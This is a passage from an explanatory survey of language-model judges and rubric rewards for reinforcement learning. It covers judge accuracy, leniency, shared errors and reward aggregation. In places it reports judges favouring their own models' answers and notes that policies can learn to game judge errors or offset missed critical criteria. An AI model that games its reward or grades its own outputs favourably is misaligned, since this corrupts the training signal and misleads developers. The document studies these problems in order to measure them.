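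A judge's probability is useful only if it matches how often the criterion is met. On chemistry answers and HealthBench, the average gap between Jev's probabilities and the actual rates was 6 to 10 percentage points. The Decider's gap was 8 points on the chemistry answers and 15 on HealthBench, where its high probabilities were too high and its low ones too low. Like a yes/no verdict, the probability doesn't show how well an answer meets the criterion, because it measures only how sure the judge is.

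A program can check some criteria without a language model, for example by counting words, running a unit test or looking for a forbidden comma. Pombal and colleagues gave 12 language models criteria of this kind from the benchmark IFEval, and the models got 81% to 91% of the verdicts right, while a program gets them all right by definition. However, a program can check only what somebody can define exactly. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) used a program to check the links in a report that contained deliberate errors, and 98.4% of the links worked. Only 18.4% of the cited sources supported the claim attached to them, but a link check can't detect that.

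Programs can also prepare the evidence for a judge. In *RubricCraft* (2026), a judge graded spreadsheets made by GPT-6 Astra. When the files contained formulas without their calculated values, the judge's verdict changed between runs on 14.5% to 16.5% of the spreadsheets, and it passed 43% to 62% of the wrong ones. The judge sometimes worked out the formulas and sometimes read old values from the file. Grading became stable only after a program recalculated the cells.

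### Repeatability

A judge may change its verdict when asked again, consistently disagree with people who know the subject, or err more often in one direction than the other. It can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Good judges now rarely change their verdicts on short, clear criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini eight times over the same answers and criteria, and its verdicts agreed 97.2% of the time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of 510 items about software. Verdicts on long reports vary more. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), Luan, Sun and colleagues put all the criteria for a financial report, often more than a hundred, into one prompt. Over three runs, 91.0% of the verdicts stayed the same. Verdicts changed most often on items about the report's insight (10.0%) and least often on items about following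 instructions (6.9%).

Small changes in verdicts can still alter which answer wins. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench answers twice, both times at temperature zero. The outcome of the comparison (win, tie or loss) was the same for 86.9% of 1,921 pairs.

High repeatability doesn't imply high accuracy. The same GPT-5 mini that agreed with itself 97.2% of the time had only moderate agreement with experts. Tkachenko and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

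kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The HealthBench physicians agreed on 77.5% of verdicts when chance would give about 65%, a kappa of roughly 0.36. In ProfBench, where experts labelled more than 3,400 pairs, GPT-5 mini's kappa was 0.94 between its own runs and 0.58 with the experts. Most of its disagreements with the experts therefore recur every time it judges the same pair.

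### Accuracy against human verdicts

GPT-5 mini's 0.58 is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. Tkachenko and colleagues, who are not experts in the subjects, relabelled 367 of the ProfBench items and reached a kappa of 0.28 with the experts, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5 mini on the same items. On the full set, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored between 0.56 and 0.58 as judges.

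On HealthBench, Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges with the majority verdict of two to five physicians on 406 answer–criterion pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna matched the majority on 70.4% of pairs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 76.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 79.6%. These rates are close to the 77.5% rate at which the physicians agreed with each other on the full set of verdicts. The judges' rates aren't strictly comparable with the physicians' rate, because Rao and Callison-Burch chose answers so that about a third met all their criteria and a third met none, which makes agreement by chance less likely.

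Judges are more accurate when the criteria are clear and the evidence is in the text. Peng and colleagues built RuVerBench from 2,458 items, each with an output, a criterion and a human label. Two groups of people labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. Annotators settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The table shows balanced accuracy for four of the 18 judges.

| Type of criterion | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-OSS-120B |
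|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research reports, overall** | 94.7 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 88.9 |
| Format | 95.6 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 93.9 |
| Dates and numbers | 93.8 | 93.3 | 91.9 | 89.2 |
| Logic | 95.7 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 84.6 |
| Facts | 93.8 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| **Coding agents, overall** | 86.5 | 89.4 | 85.0 | 77.1 |
| Requested outcome | 84.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 84.9 |
| Planning and progress | 83.7 | 92.6 | 82.7 | 74.4 |
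| Use of tools | 90.3 | 89.7 | 81.8 | 73.6 |
| System and project rules | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 75.6 |

Peng and colleagues also compared the human annotators' original labels with the final ones, and the annotators scored 94.5 on the reports and 90.5 on the coding records. The best judge in each area is therefore about as accurate as a trained annotator. But these results are for well-written rubrics, because Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check. Weak judges were much worse. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.6 on the reports, barely above guessing.

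Most judges made more mistakes on criteria about logic and facts when grading reports, and on criteria about tools and rules when grading coding records. Peng and colleagues read the mistakes and found two recurring patterns. In the first, the judge passes work that meets only part of a requirement. For example, one coding agent had hidden instructions not to reveal secret keys and not to mention that rule. The agent refused to show a key but quoted the rule, and the judge still passed it on not mentioning the rule because it had kept the key secret. In the second pattern, the judge adds a requirement that the criterion doesn't contain, such as a particular wording.

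Telling the judge to be strict doesn't reliably fix this. On the coding records, a prompt requiring explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, a stronger judge, by 9.2.

RubricEval concentrates on difficult cases in instruction following. Its 3,486 items come from a pool of 20,685 criteria, and four judge models disagreed on each of them when given the whole checklist at once. On the items in the easy part, the four agreed when given the criteria one at a time. For the hard part, two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were given the judges' reasons and had to agree on a label. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easy part and 56.0% on the hard part, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%.

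These results are useful for finding judges' weak points but not for estimating how often judges err in ordinary use, because the easiest items are missing. The labels are also imperfect, as people agreed with them 85% of the time on a sample of 160 items. o3 scored highest on the hard part, at 84.8%, but it helped set the labels.

Most judges did badly on criteria about staying in a role, staying on topic, general quality and completing the task, all of which leave room for interpretation. They also had trouble with format and structure, which was the easiest category for most judges on RuVerBench's reports. The selection of disputed items may explain the difference, since people rarely dispute simple format checks, such as whether a report has headings. Judges also have individual weaknesses. On criteria about the order of items, GPT-4o was right 61.3% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 94.7%.

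A criterion can also be hard to judge because its boundary with another one is unclear. Leung and colleagues asked judges whether a cited source was relevant to a claim and, separately, whether it supported the claim. One claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that calls it infinite. The textbook is relevant but contradicts the claim. Judges often mixed up the two questions in such cases. They agreed with the final labels less on relevance (kappa of 0.32 to 0.64 across eight judges) than on support (0.58 to 0.70), although relevance sounds like the simpler test. GPT-5 mini, one of the cheapest judges, scored highest on relevance.

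The reference material a judge is given may matter more than the choice of model. Lin had six inexpensive judges mark answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams, using the full marking scheme, only the official answer, or neither. Removing the detailed criteria had no measurable effect on the 12 questions in this test as long as the official answer remained. Removing the official answer too raised the average mark by 7% of full marks and lowered reliability from 0.89 to 0.63. Reliability here is the share of variation in marks that reflects the answers and not the judges. Lin had no human markers, but the judges gave the official answers 99% of full marks and always gave blank sheets zero, so they weren't just agreeing on arbitrary numbers. Open medical questions often have no official answer, so the criterion has to contain the facts.

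### Leniency, length and self-preference

Two equally accurate judges can have very different effects. Suppose 80 of 100 answers meet a criterion. A lenient judge passes all 80, but also passes 10 of the 20 that fail. A strict judge rejects all 20 failing answers, but also rejects 10 that meet the criterion. Both are right 90% of the time. The lenient judge gives the point to half of the failing answers, a false positive rate of 50%. The strict judge has a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 12.5%. Leung and colleagues found large differences of this kind between judges with similar accuracy, and they recommend measuring the direction of a judge's errors before using it for training.

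Some judge models are much more lenient than others. Tkachenko and colleagues had three judges score the same HealthBench answers with the same physicians' rubrics. The average score was 0.74 from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 0.68 from GPT-5 mini and 0.57 from Claude Sonnet 5. All three still ranked the two trained models being compared in the same order. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini rechecked about 1,190 verdicts by Gemini 3.1 Pro on whether answers had respected a constraint. It changed 195 from a fail to a pass and 16 from a pass to a fail. GPT-5 changed 129 to a pass and 20 to a fail.

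The task affects leniency as well. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records, where it often treated optional steps as required, but lenient on research reports. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, differences in severity between judges accounted for 16.7% of the variation in essay marks, and another 14.3% came from judges reacting differently to particular essays. On Lin's exam questions, the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation, probably because most questions had an official answer or a detailed marking scheme.

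If a judge is equally lenient towards every answer to a prompt, an algorithm such as GRPO removes much of the effect by comparing answers within a group, but leniency towards particular kinds of answer remains. Judges may also become less reliable as answers improve. In *Autorubric*, two judges assessed three research systems, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the strongest.

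There is little evidence on whether rubric judges favour long answers. Lin found that longer answers to the same exam question earned higher marks, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, but a comparison of the models that wrote the answers showed no reward for length itself. A longer answer can earn more marks by containing more of what the official answer requires. These results don't show whether judges favour length on criteria such as "explains the risks clearly", where they have no official answer to check against.

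Rubrics do not prevent judges from favouring their own answers. Pombal and colleagues tested this with 12 models that both wrote answers and judged them. They measured how often a judge marked a failed criterion as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

For objective criteria, the judge had to decide whether code would pass unit tests from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This could partly be because strong models make subtle mistakes that any judge would miss, so Pombal and colleagues compared code of similar difficulty to judge. GPT-5's ratio remained between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty groups, and in the easiest group it made no such errors on its own code. The ratio exaggerates the practical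 effect, since GPT-5 was right on 97% of all these verdicts. On IFEval's simple instructions, only two of the 12 judges had a ratio statistically distinguishable from 1.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave its own answers 4.6 points more out of 100 than its general leniency would predict, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave its own answers 10.9 points more. Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly than those of other models. These figures use the majority vote of five language models as the reference, not physicians' verdicts. Judges were especially prone to favor their own answers on criteria that describe faults and on those about communication and emergency referrals.

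Pombal and colleagues also compared ways of judging on IFEval. Self-preference was much stronger when the judge chose between two answers than when it gave verdicts, and about as strong with verdicts as with a single overall score. Rubrics therefore have an advantage over preference labels from the same judge, but it seems to come from judging each answer alone, since overall scores share it. Lin found no preference for the judge's own model family on exam questions, which suggests that an official answer can suppress self-preference.

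### When judges agree with one another

Human verdicts are expensive, so developers often check a judge by comparing it with other judges. Rao and Callison-Burch tested how reliable this check is. They took 5,003 answer–criterion pairs from seven public benchmarks with human labels and divided them into nine panels. Two panels, chemistry answers and HealthBench, had yes/no criteria. The other seven mostly had ordinal criteria, for which the judge picked a level on a scale. Every judge received the same criteria, with no examples.

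The table compares Jev and the three language models on the ordinal panels. It uses a form of kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones. The last column shows how well one human rater agreed with the average of the others.

| Ordinal panel | Judge with judge | Judge with human label | Rater with other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single turns of dialogue | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
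| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Dialogue replies (Topical-Chat) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Dialogue replies (PersonaChat) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On all seven panels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels, and replacing Jev with the Decider gave the same result. That alone doesn't prove that the judges shared mistakes, because the human labels are noisy. On four panels, the judges matched the labels better than one rater matched the others.

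Particular errors give stronger evidence that the judges share mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident wrong answers on each ordinal panel, 84 in total, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Without shared errors, the expected rate is 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that same wrong level on other items with the same criterion and human label. This expected rate is high because the judges tend to mark lower than people do, so they often pick the same wrong level anyway. For the Decider's most confident errors, the models repeated 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%.

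More expensive language models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors, and with more reasoning the share was 97.2%. Sending the decision model's less certain verdicts to a language model saved money, but it raised accuracy by at most 3.7 points over the best single judge tested alongside it. The gain was at most 2 points when the best judge was chosen from both the cheap and the expensive models.

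However, some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. Of Jev's 84 confident errors, 72 were on panels with several raters, and the raters had disagreed with one another on 62 of those 72 items. The judges also lacked the instructions that the human raters had received. In the essay panel, people gave one of the top two levels in 36.3% of cases, while Jev and the three language models each did so in at most 4.2%. If the raters had learned to compare essays with those of other learners, judges that read the scale literally would all mark too low, so they would agree with one another but still be wrong by the raters' standard.

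Agreement between judges is weak evidence that a verdict is right if the judges tend to make the same errors. Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of yes/no verdicts. If their errors are independent, they agree 68% of the time, and a verdict they agree on is right 94% of the time. If instead each judge is wrong on 80% of the verdicts the other gets wrong, they agree more often, 92% of the time, but a shared verdict is right only 83% of the time.

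Judges do not always share errors to this extent. Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found an average overlap of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records, concluding that strong judges fail in different ways. The overlap is still greater than chance would produce, since independent errors would overlap by no more than about the judges' error rates, which were roughly 7% and 13%.

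Unanimous verdicts have sometimes been very accurate. In RubricEval, when four judges from different families agreed, they matched human labels 96.6% of the time, while a majority vote on disputed items was right only 69.5% of the time. Luan and colleagues compared three language models with three financial analysts, each with about ten years of experience, on 4,052 verdicts about financial reports. When all three models agreed and all three analysts agreed, the two groups gave the same verdict 98.67% of the time. This figure excludes items that divided the analysts, which made up 16.6% of those on which the models were unanimous. Across all items, the majority verdicts of the two groups matched 90.4% of the time.

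The criteria probably account for much of the difference. Whether a financial report gives a particular figure is a matter of fact, while the right level for an essay depends on conventions. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of criterion on the same answers. Three people and five language models each rated all 1,182 questions and answers, which were in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlations between pairs of raters.

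| What the rater assessed | Model with model | Model with person | Person with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

On task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can verify, the models agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other. The figure was 58% for linguistic acceptability and 66% for hallucinations, even though the models agreed with one another about as much as people did. Checking only the models' agreement with each other would not have revealed the problem.

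Mukherjee and colleagues also measure the gap as the angle between raters' scores, treating each rater's scores as a direction, so that identical patterns are 0° apart and unrelated ones 90°. To make the comparison fair, they left out one person at a time and compared both that person and the models with the average of the other two people. The models were 4.3° further from that average than the left-out person on task quality, but 11.0° further on linguistic acceptability and 9.3° on hallucinations. Averaging several models didn't close the gap, because it moved the scores towards what the models had in common.

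The finding about verifiable criteria rests on only one criterion, task quality. A criterion also isn't necessarily safe to leave to the judges just because it concerns facts. Hallucinations are factual errors, but Mukherjee and colleagues class them among the subjective criteria, and the three people agreed less about them than about task quality. A developer can find out which kind a criterion is by having several people judge the same sample of answers. If the people agree with one another and the judges agree with them, unanimity among the judges on similar items is some evidence that their verdict is right.

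## Combining many verdicts into one reward

An algorithm such as GRPO takes one number per answer, so an aggregation rule has to combine the judge's verdicts on the individual criteria into a single reward. The rule determines which answers score higher and how much a wrong verdict distorts the reward.

### Weighted sums

The usual rule is the weighted share of criteria met. When some items subtract points for faults, the formula becomes

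reward = clip[(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (sum of the positive weights)]

Here a criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, and c = 1 means the answer has that fault. "Clip" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes how HealthBench scores answers this way, with each criterion worth between −10 and +10 points. Dividing by the available points puts short and long rubrics on the same scale.

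Suppose a rubric offers 20 points and subtracts 10 for one fault. An answer that earns 12 points scores 0.60, or 0.10 if it also has the fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reverses such items in a replication on HealthBench, so that avoiding the fault earns 10 points. In this example, the total available rises to 30, and the same two answers score 0.73 and 0.40. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, adjusts scores using the lowest score the rubric allows, partly so that the average doesn't shift when a penalty for a fault is reworded as a reward for avoiding it.

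For training on a single prompt, the choice between the original and reversed scores matters less than it appears from these numbers. The reversed score, (points + 10) / 30, is a linear function of the original, so the answers keep their order and the relative gaps between them. If GRPO divides by the group's spread, both scores give the policy the same update. Clipping negative scores to 0 does make a difference. An answer that earns 2 points and has the fault would score −0.40, but clipping raises this to 0, the same as an empty answer, so the policy can't learn that the empty answer is safer.

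Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by wording each pitfall as something to avoid ("The response avoids misinformation"). They use weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for pitfalls, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones, so four optional criteria together outweigh one essential criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies a weakness of the weighted sum, which is that a policy can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. It groups some criteria so that an answer earns a group's points only by meeting every criterion in that group.

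The extreme version is an all-pass reward, which equals 1 if every criterion is met and 0 otherwise. Answers A and B to the woman with diabetes would both get 0. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that this rule gives every partly successful answer the same reward, so a policy that never fully succeeds learns nothing from it.

Criteria can also depend on one another. An answer shouldn't earn a point for saying when to repeat a dose of sugar if it never says to take sugar, but a judge that checks each criterion separately may award the point. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) links such criteria in a graph and adjusts each one's score based on the criteria it depends on before adding up the scores.

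### One score for the whole rubric

The judge can also do the combining itself, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. It reads the answer and the full rubric, which has labels such as "essential" instead of numerical weights, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. A developer then rescales the rating to between 0 and 1.

Asking the judge for a single rating based on the whole rubric takes only one call per answer, and nobody has to choose weights. The judge can also apply rules that a sum can't express. For example, it could decide that B's false claim about insulin outweighs everything else in the answer, whereas a sum with equal weights takes away only one point in eight. However, there is no record of which criteria the answer met, so a developer can't check individual verdicts or reweight them later. The rating is also still an overall score, so it may carry the biases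 of overall scores. Gunjal and colleagues found that policies trained on these ratings did somewhat better than policies trained on a fixed weighted sum.

### Ties and criteria that teach nothing

Eight equally weighted criteria allow nine totals, and a rating from 1 to 10 allows ten values, so some answers in a group of 16 must tie under either method. Unequal weights create more distinct totals but don't remove ties. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, scored groups of eight answers with the rubric's own points and found that 5.8% of pairs tied on a medical dataset and 20.6% on a science dataset.

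GRPO makes the number of useful criteria smaller than the number in the rubric, because the policy learns only from differences within a group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If every answer in the group meets a criterion, or none does, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward and to the average, so subtracting the average removes it. In the groups that Yazdani and colleagues studied, between 52% and 81% of criteria had the same verdict for every answer, depending on the dataset and the policy. A developer who pays for 20 verdicts per answer may get information from only four to ten of them.

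A criterion that every answer meets can still do harm if the judge gets it wrong. Suppose eight answers each meet six of eight criteria, but the judge wrongly marks one criterion as unmet for one of them. That answer scores 0.625 and the rest score 0.75. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its small standard deviation, which gives the misjudged answer an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. These advantages would be the same if the criterion were worth a tenth as much, because the division rescales the differences in score. Some versions of GRPO omit the division, so small differences in score produce small advantages.

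Replacing yes/no verdicts with a more finely graded score reduces ties. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of scoring criteria with the small judge Mistral-7B. They counted how often each method put a whole group of answers in the right order, based on the number of criteria each answer truly meets. On a dataset with known labels, adding up yes/no verdicts ordered 31.4% of groups correctly, compared with 74.6% for adding up probabilities of "yes" and 75.3% for adding up log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no"). The measure is strict, since one tie between answers of different quality makes the whole group count as a failure.

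### How wrong verdicts change the reward

Let p be the judge's false positive rate and q its false negative rate. The average verdict is then 1 − q when the truth is 1 and p when the truth is 0. One formula covers both cases:

expected verdict = p + (1 − p − q) × truth

If a judge passes an unmet criterion with probability p and fails a met one with probability q, the difference in expected reward between meeting and missing the criterion shrinks from 1 to J = 1 − p − q, which statisticians call Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that answers without regard to the truth. The constant p appears in every answer's expected reward, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards. Uniform leniency therefore matters only because a higher p lowers J.

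With illustrative rates of p = 0.10 and q = 0.07, J is 0.83. Suppose answer A truly meets six of the eight criteria and answer B meets four. Their expected rewards are 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.75 = 0.72 and 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.50 = 0.52, so the true gap of 0.25 shrinks to about 0.21.

A smaller gap would not matter if the rewards always came out at their expected values, but individual verdicts vary. A verdict on a met criterion has a variance of q(1 − q) = 0.065, and a verdict on an unmet one has a variance of p(1 − p) = 0.09. The two answers have ten met and six unmet criteria between them. If all the errors are independent, the variance of the difference in rewards is

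(10 × 0.0651 + 6 × 0.09) / 8² = 0.0186

and the standard deviation is 0.136. The expected gap is thus about 1.52 standard deviations. If the difference follows a normal distribution, A gets the higher reward about 94% of the time.

The normal approximation treats the rewards as continuous and so ignores ties. When the possible totals are counted exactly, A scores higher in 87% of cases, the answers tie in 10%, and B scores higher in 3%. Errors in this setting therefore produce a tie more often than they put B ahead.

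The calculation also shows how uninformative criteria add noise. A and B both meet two of the criteria, explaining the reason for starting insulin and leaving the dose to the doctor. These two criteria add nothing to the gap between A and B but account for 22% of the variance. Without them, the approximate figure rises from 94% to 96%.

Weights matter too. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that a weighted rubric averages out independent noise as well as an equally weighted one with

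effective number of criteria = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective number of criteria in a weighted rubric is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With equal weights, it equals the actual number of criteria. If "no invented medical facts" has a weight of 10 and the other seven criteria each have a weight of 1, it is only 2.7. Giving a critical criterion an appropriately large weight makes the reward depend heavily on one verdict, which is the one most worth checking twice.

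An all-pass reward, which requires the judge to pass every criterion, is even more sensitive to judge errors. At the same error rates, a judge would pass a perfect answer on all eight criteria only 0.93⁸ = 56% of the time.

### Errors that occur together

The 94% figure assumes independent errors. If the judge marks an answer down for its style on several criteria, or misreads one sentence that bears on several criteria, errors within that answer occur together. Suppose any two errors within an answer have a correlation of 0.5. The variance then grows by a factor of about 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, the standard deviation rises to 0.289, and A scores higher only about 76% of the time.

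Adding more criteria barely helps in that case, as with Shen and colleagues' bound. With 80 criteria in the same proportions, the figure rises from 76% to about 78%. Bhattarai and colleagues likewise caution that their formula holds only for independent errors.

Errors that affect both answers equally do less harm. If a criterion is ambiguous and the judge reads it too strictly for both A and B, both lose the point and the gap between them is unchanged. The most damaging errors favour one kind of answer. If B's confident tone leads the judge to credit half of the criteria that B misses, B's expected reward rises to 0.715 and A's lead almost disappears. The table lists these cases, all calculated with the normal approximation.

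| Errors | Expected gap | Standard deviation | A ranked above B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.21 | 0.136 | 94% |
| Correlated at 0.5 within each answer | 0.21 | 0.289 | 76% |
| The same, with the two answers' total errors also correlated at 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.205 | 84% |
| Independent, but the false positive rate for B is 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.169 | 52% |

In the last case, no number of extra criteria would restore the lead, because the errors are part of the expected reward and so do not average out.

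### Comparison with a flipped preference label

The same algebra applies to preference labels. If a labeller picks the wrong answer with probability e, the expected label is e + (1 − 2e) × truth. On this one pair, the combined verdicts are about as reliable as a label that is wrong 6% of the time if their errors are independent, or 24% of the time if their errors are correlated.

Real preference labels may lie between the two. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which would correspond to an error rate of about 16% if every pair had a right answer and all contractors made errors independently at the same rate. This estimate is rough because contractors also disagree when they want different things. The 94% is how often the verdicts give the same order as a perfect judge applying the rubric, and that order may be wrong.

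Verdict errors also depend on how far apart the answers are. With independent errors, A would come out ahead 78% of the time if B met five criteria instead of four. If A met seven and B three, the figure would be 99.9%. A label flipped at a fixed rate would be wrong as often on the obvious pair as on the close one. (People also make fewer mistakes on obvious pairs, so a fixed rate is a little unfair to them.)

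Random errors in preference labels or rubric verdicts don't change the direction of learning on average. Suppose a reward model should learn a gap of 2 between two answers, meaning people prefer the better one 88% of the time. If 16% of the labels are flipped, the observed rate falls to 76% and the model learns a gap of about 1.1, but it still ranks the answers correctly. With verdicts under GRPO, the average update is in the right direction as long as J is above zero.

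Experiments with automatic checks support this, within limits. Among the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, one found that Qwen2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even when the reward was flipped on 40% of mathematics questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Another study found that false positives did more harm than false negatives when J was the same. These experiments used one check per answer, and the errors were random. Errors that depend on what the policy writes are more dangerous, because the policy can learn to trigger them.

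### Criteria with unequal error rates

So far J has been the same for every criterion. In practice, judges separate met from unmet criteria much better on some items than on others, and the real influence of a criterion is its weight multiplied by its J. Suppose J is 0.5 on the four criteria where A is ahead, three about safety and one about invented facts, and 0.9 on the two where B is ahead, reassurance and plain language. The expected gap falls to

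(4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.9) / 8 = 0.025

The rubric gives every criterion the same weight, but the reward almost ignores A's advantage because the judge is bad at detecting it.

Fan and colleagues call this reward gain imbalance. With Mistral-7B's yes/no verdicts, J averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across criteria. Part of that spread is probably sampling noise, because they estimated J separately for each group of answers. With log-odds scores, the judge ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better answer and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

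Correcting the imbalance by rescaling each criterion, so that meeting it always adds the same amount on average, can make the rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues tried this with the true labels, which a developer would not normally have, the share of groups in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small J also magnifies the noise, so the criteria that the judge assesses least accurately gain influence. Fan and colleagues' method limits the imbalance instead of removing it. It estimates a typical low and a typical high score from the current group of answers and cuts off anything beyond them, so that no single criterion can dominate. Among the methods they compared, it ranked answers best and led to the highest score on the benchmark WritingBench after training.

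### Learning how informative each criterion is

Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a method from educational testing. Exam designers use item response theory to estimate a student's ability from right and wrong answers, allowing for the fact that some questions are harder or more revealing than others. In Rubric Response Theory (RRT), the criteria take the place of the questions and the policy's answers take the place of the students. The probability that an answer of quality z meets a criterion is

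P(met) = Φ(a(z − b))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The difficulty b is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination a controls how steeply that chance rises with quality near b.

RRT assumes that z is probably near zero, then finds the value of z that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts and uses it as the reward. An answer gains more from meeting a hard criterion than an easy one, and loses more from failing an easy criterion than a hard one. Suppose a rubric has two criteria with difficulties of 1 and 0, both with a discrimination of 1. An answer that meets only the harder one gets a reward of about 0.30, and an answer that meets only the easier one gets about 0.25. A sum with equal weights would give both answers the same reward.

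Each prompt has its own criteria, so RRT can't look up their difficulty from past results. Instead, a small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion, and it keeps training on new verdicts as the policy improves. The network matters more than the formula. When Yazdani and colleagues estimated difficulty from observed pass rates instead, the policy did about as well as with ordinary weighted sums.

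With the full RRT method, Qwen3.5-4B met 75.1% of criteria on average across four datasets, compared with 73.4% after training on the rubric's points. Its answers were also shorter. The gain is notable because the rubric points used to train the baseline are close to what the test measured. It did not carry over to Qwen3.5-2B, where RRT was 0.2 points behind, or to Llama 3.1 8B, where it was 0.1 points ahead. Each result comes from a single training run.

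RRT's practical benefit may be faster training. A criterion that almost all or almost no answers will meet provides little information, so RRT can choose which criteria to send to the judge. When the judge checked half of the criteria, RRT's average score stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric, and each training step took 24% to 29% less time.

Yazdani and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the verdicts. When the errors fell on a fixed 30% of the criteria, RRT preserved the correct update better than a count of criteria met, because it could learn to rely on the other criteria. It did slightly worse when errors were spread evenly over all criteria or favoured long answers. A judge that is lenient towards long answers marks them as meeting more criteria of every kind, and RRT cannot distinguish this from higher quality.

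RRT also assumes that all the criteria in a rubric measure one underlying quality. The diabetes example doesn't fit this well, since A leads on safety while B leads on reassurance and readability. Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several qualities for rubrics with such trade-offs. Like the weights in RRD, discrimination doesn't reflect how much a criterion matters to the patient.

### Comparing answers criterion by criterion

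A judge can compare two answers on each criterion instead of judging each answer alone. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenRS, a system developed at Alibaba that does this. OpenRS starts from general written guidance on what makes a good criterion. The judge reads both answers, lists the important differences between them and writes weighted criteria for those differences. It then scores each criterion from −2, if the first answer is clearly worse, to +2, if it is clearly better. A program computes the weighted average of these scores.

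The criteria for comparing A and B would probably leave out the two points on which they tie. If A is clearly better on the three safety points and on truthfulness, and B is slightly better on reassurance and plain language, equal weights give (4 × 2 − 2 × 1) / 6 = 1.0 on a scale from −2 to 2. Unlike a sum of yes/no verdicts, this score reflects how large the differences are. If the judge reads a criterion too strictly or too leniently, the error also tends to affect both answers and cancel out.

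Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers would take 120 comparisons. OpenRS instead picks one answer at random and compares the other 15 with it. The reward is the score from that comparison, plus a bonus or penalty for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Because the judge writes new criteria for each pair, one answer's reward may depend mainly on tone and another's on accuracy, but GRPO compares them as though they were on the same scale.

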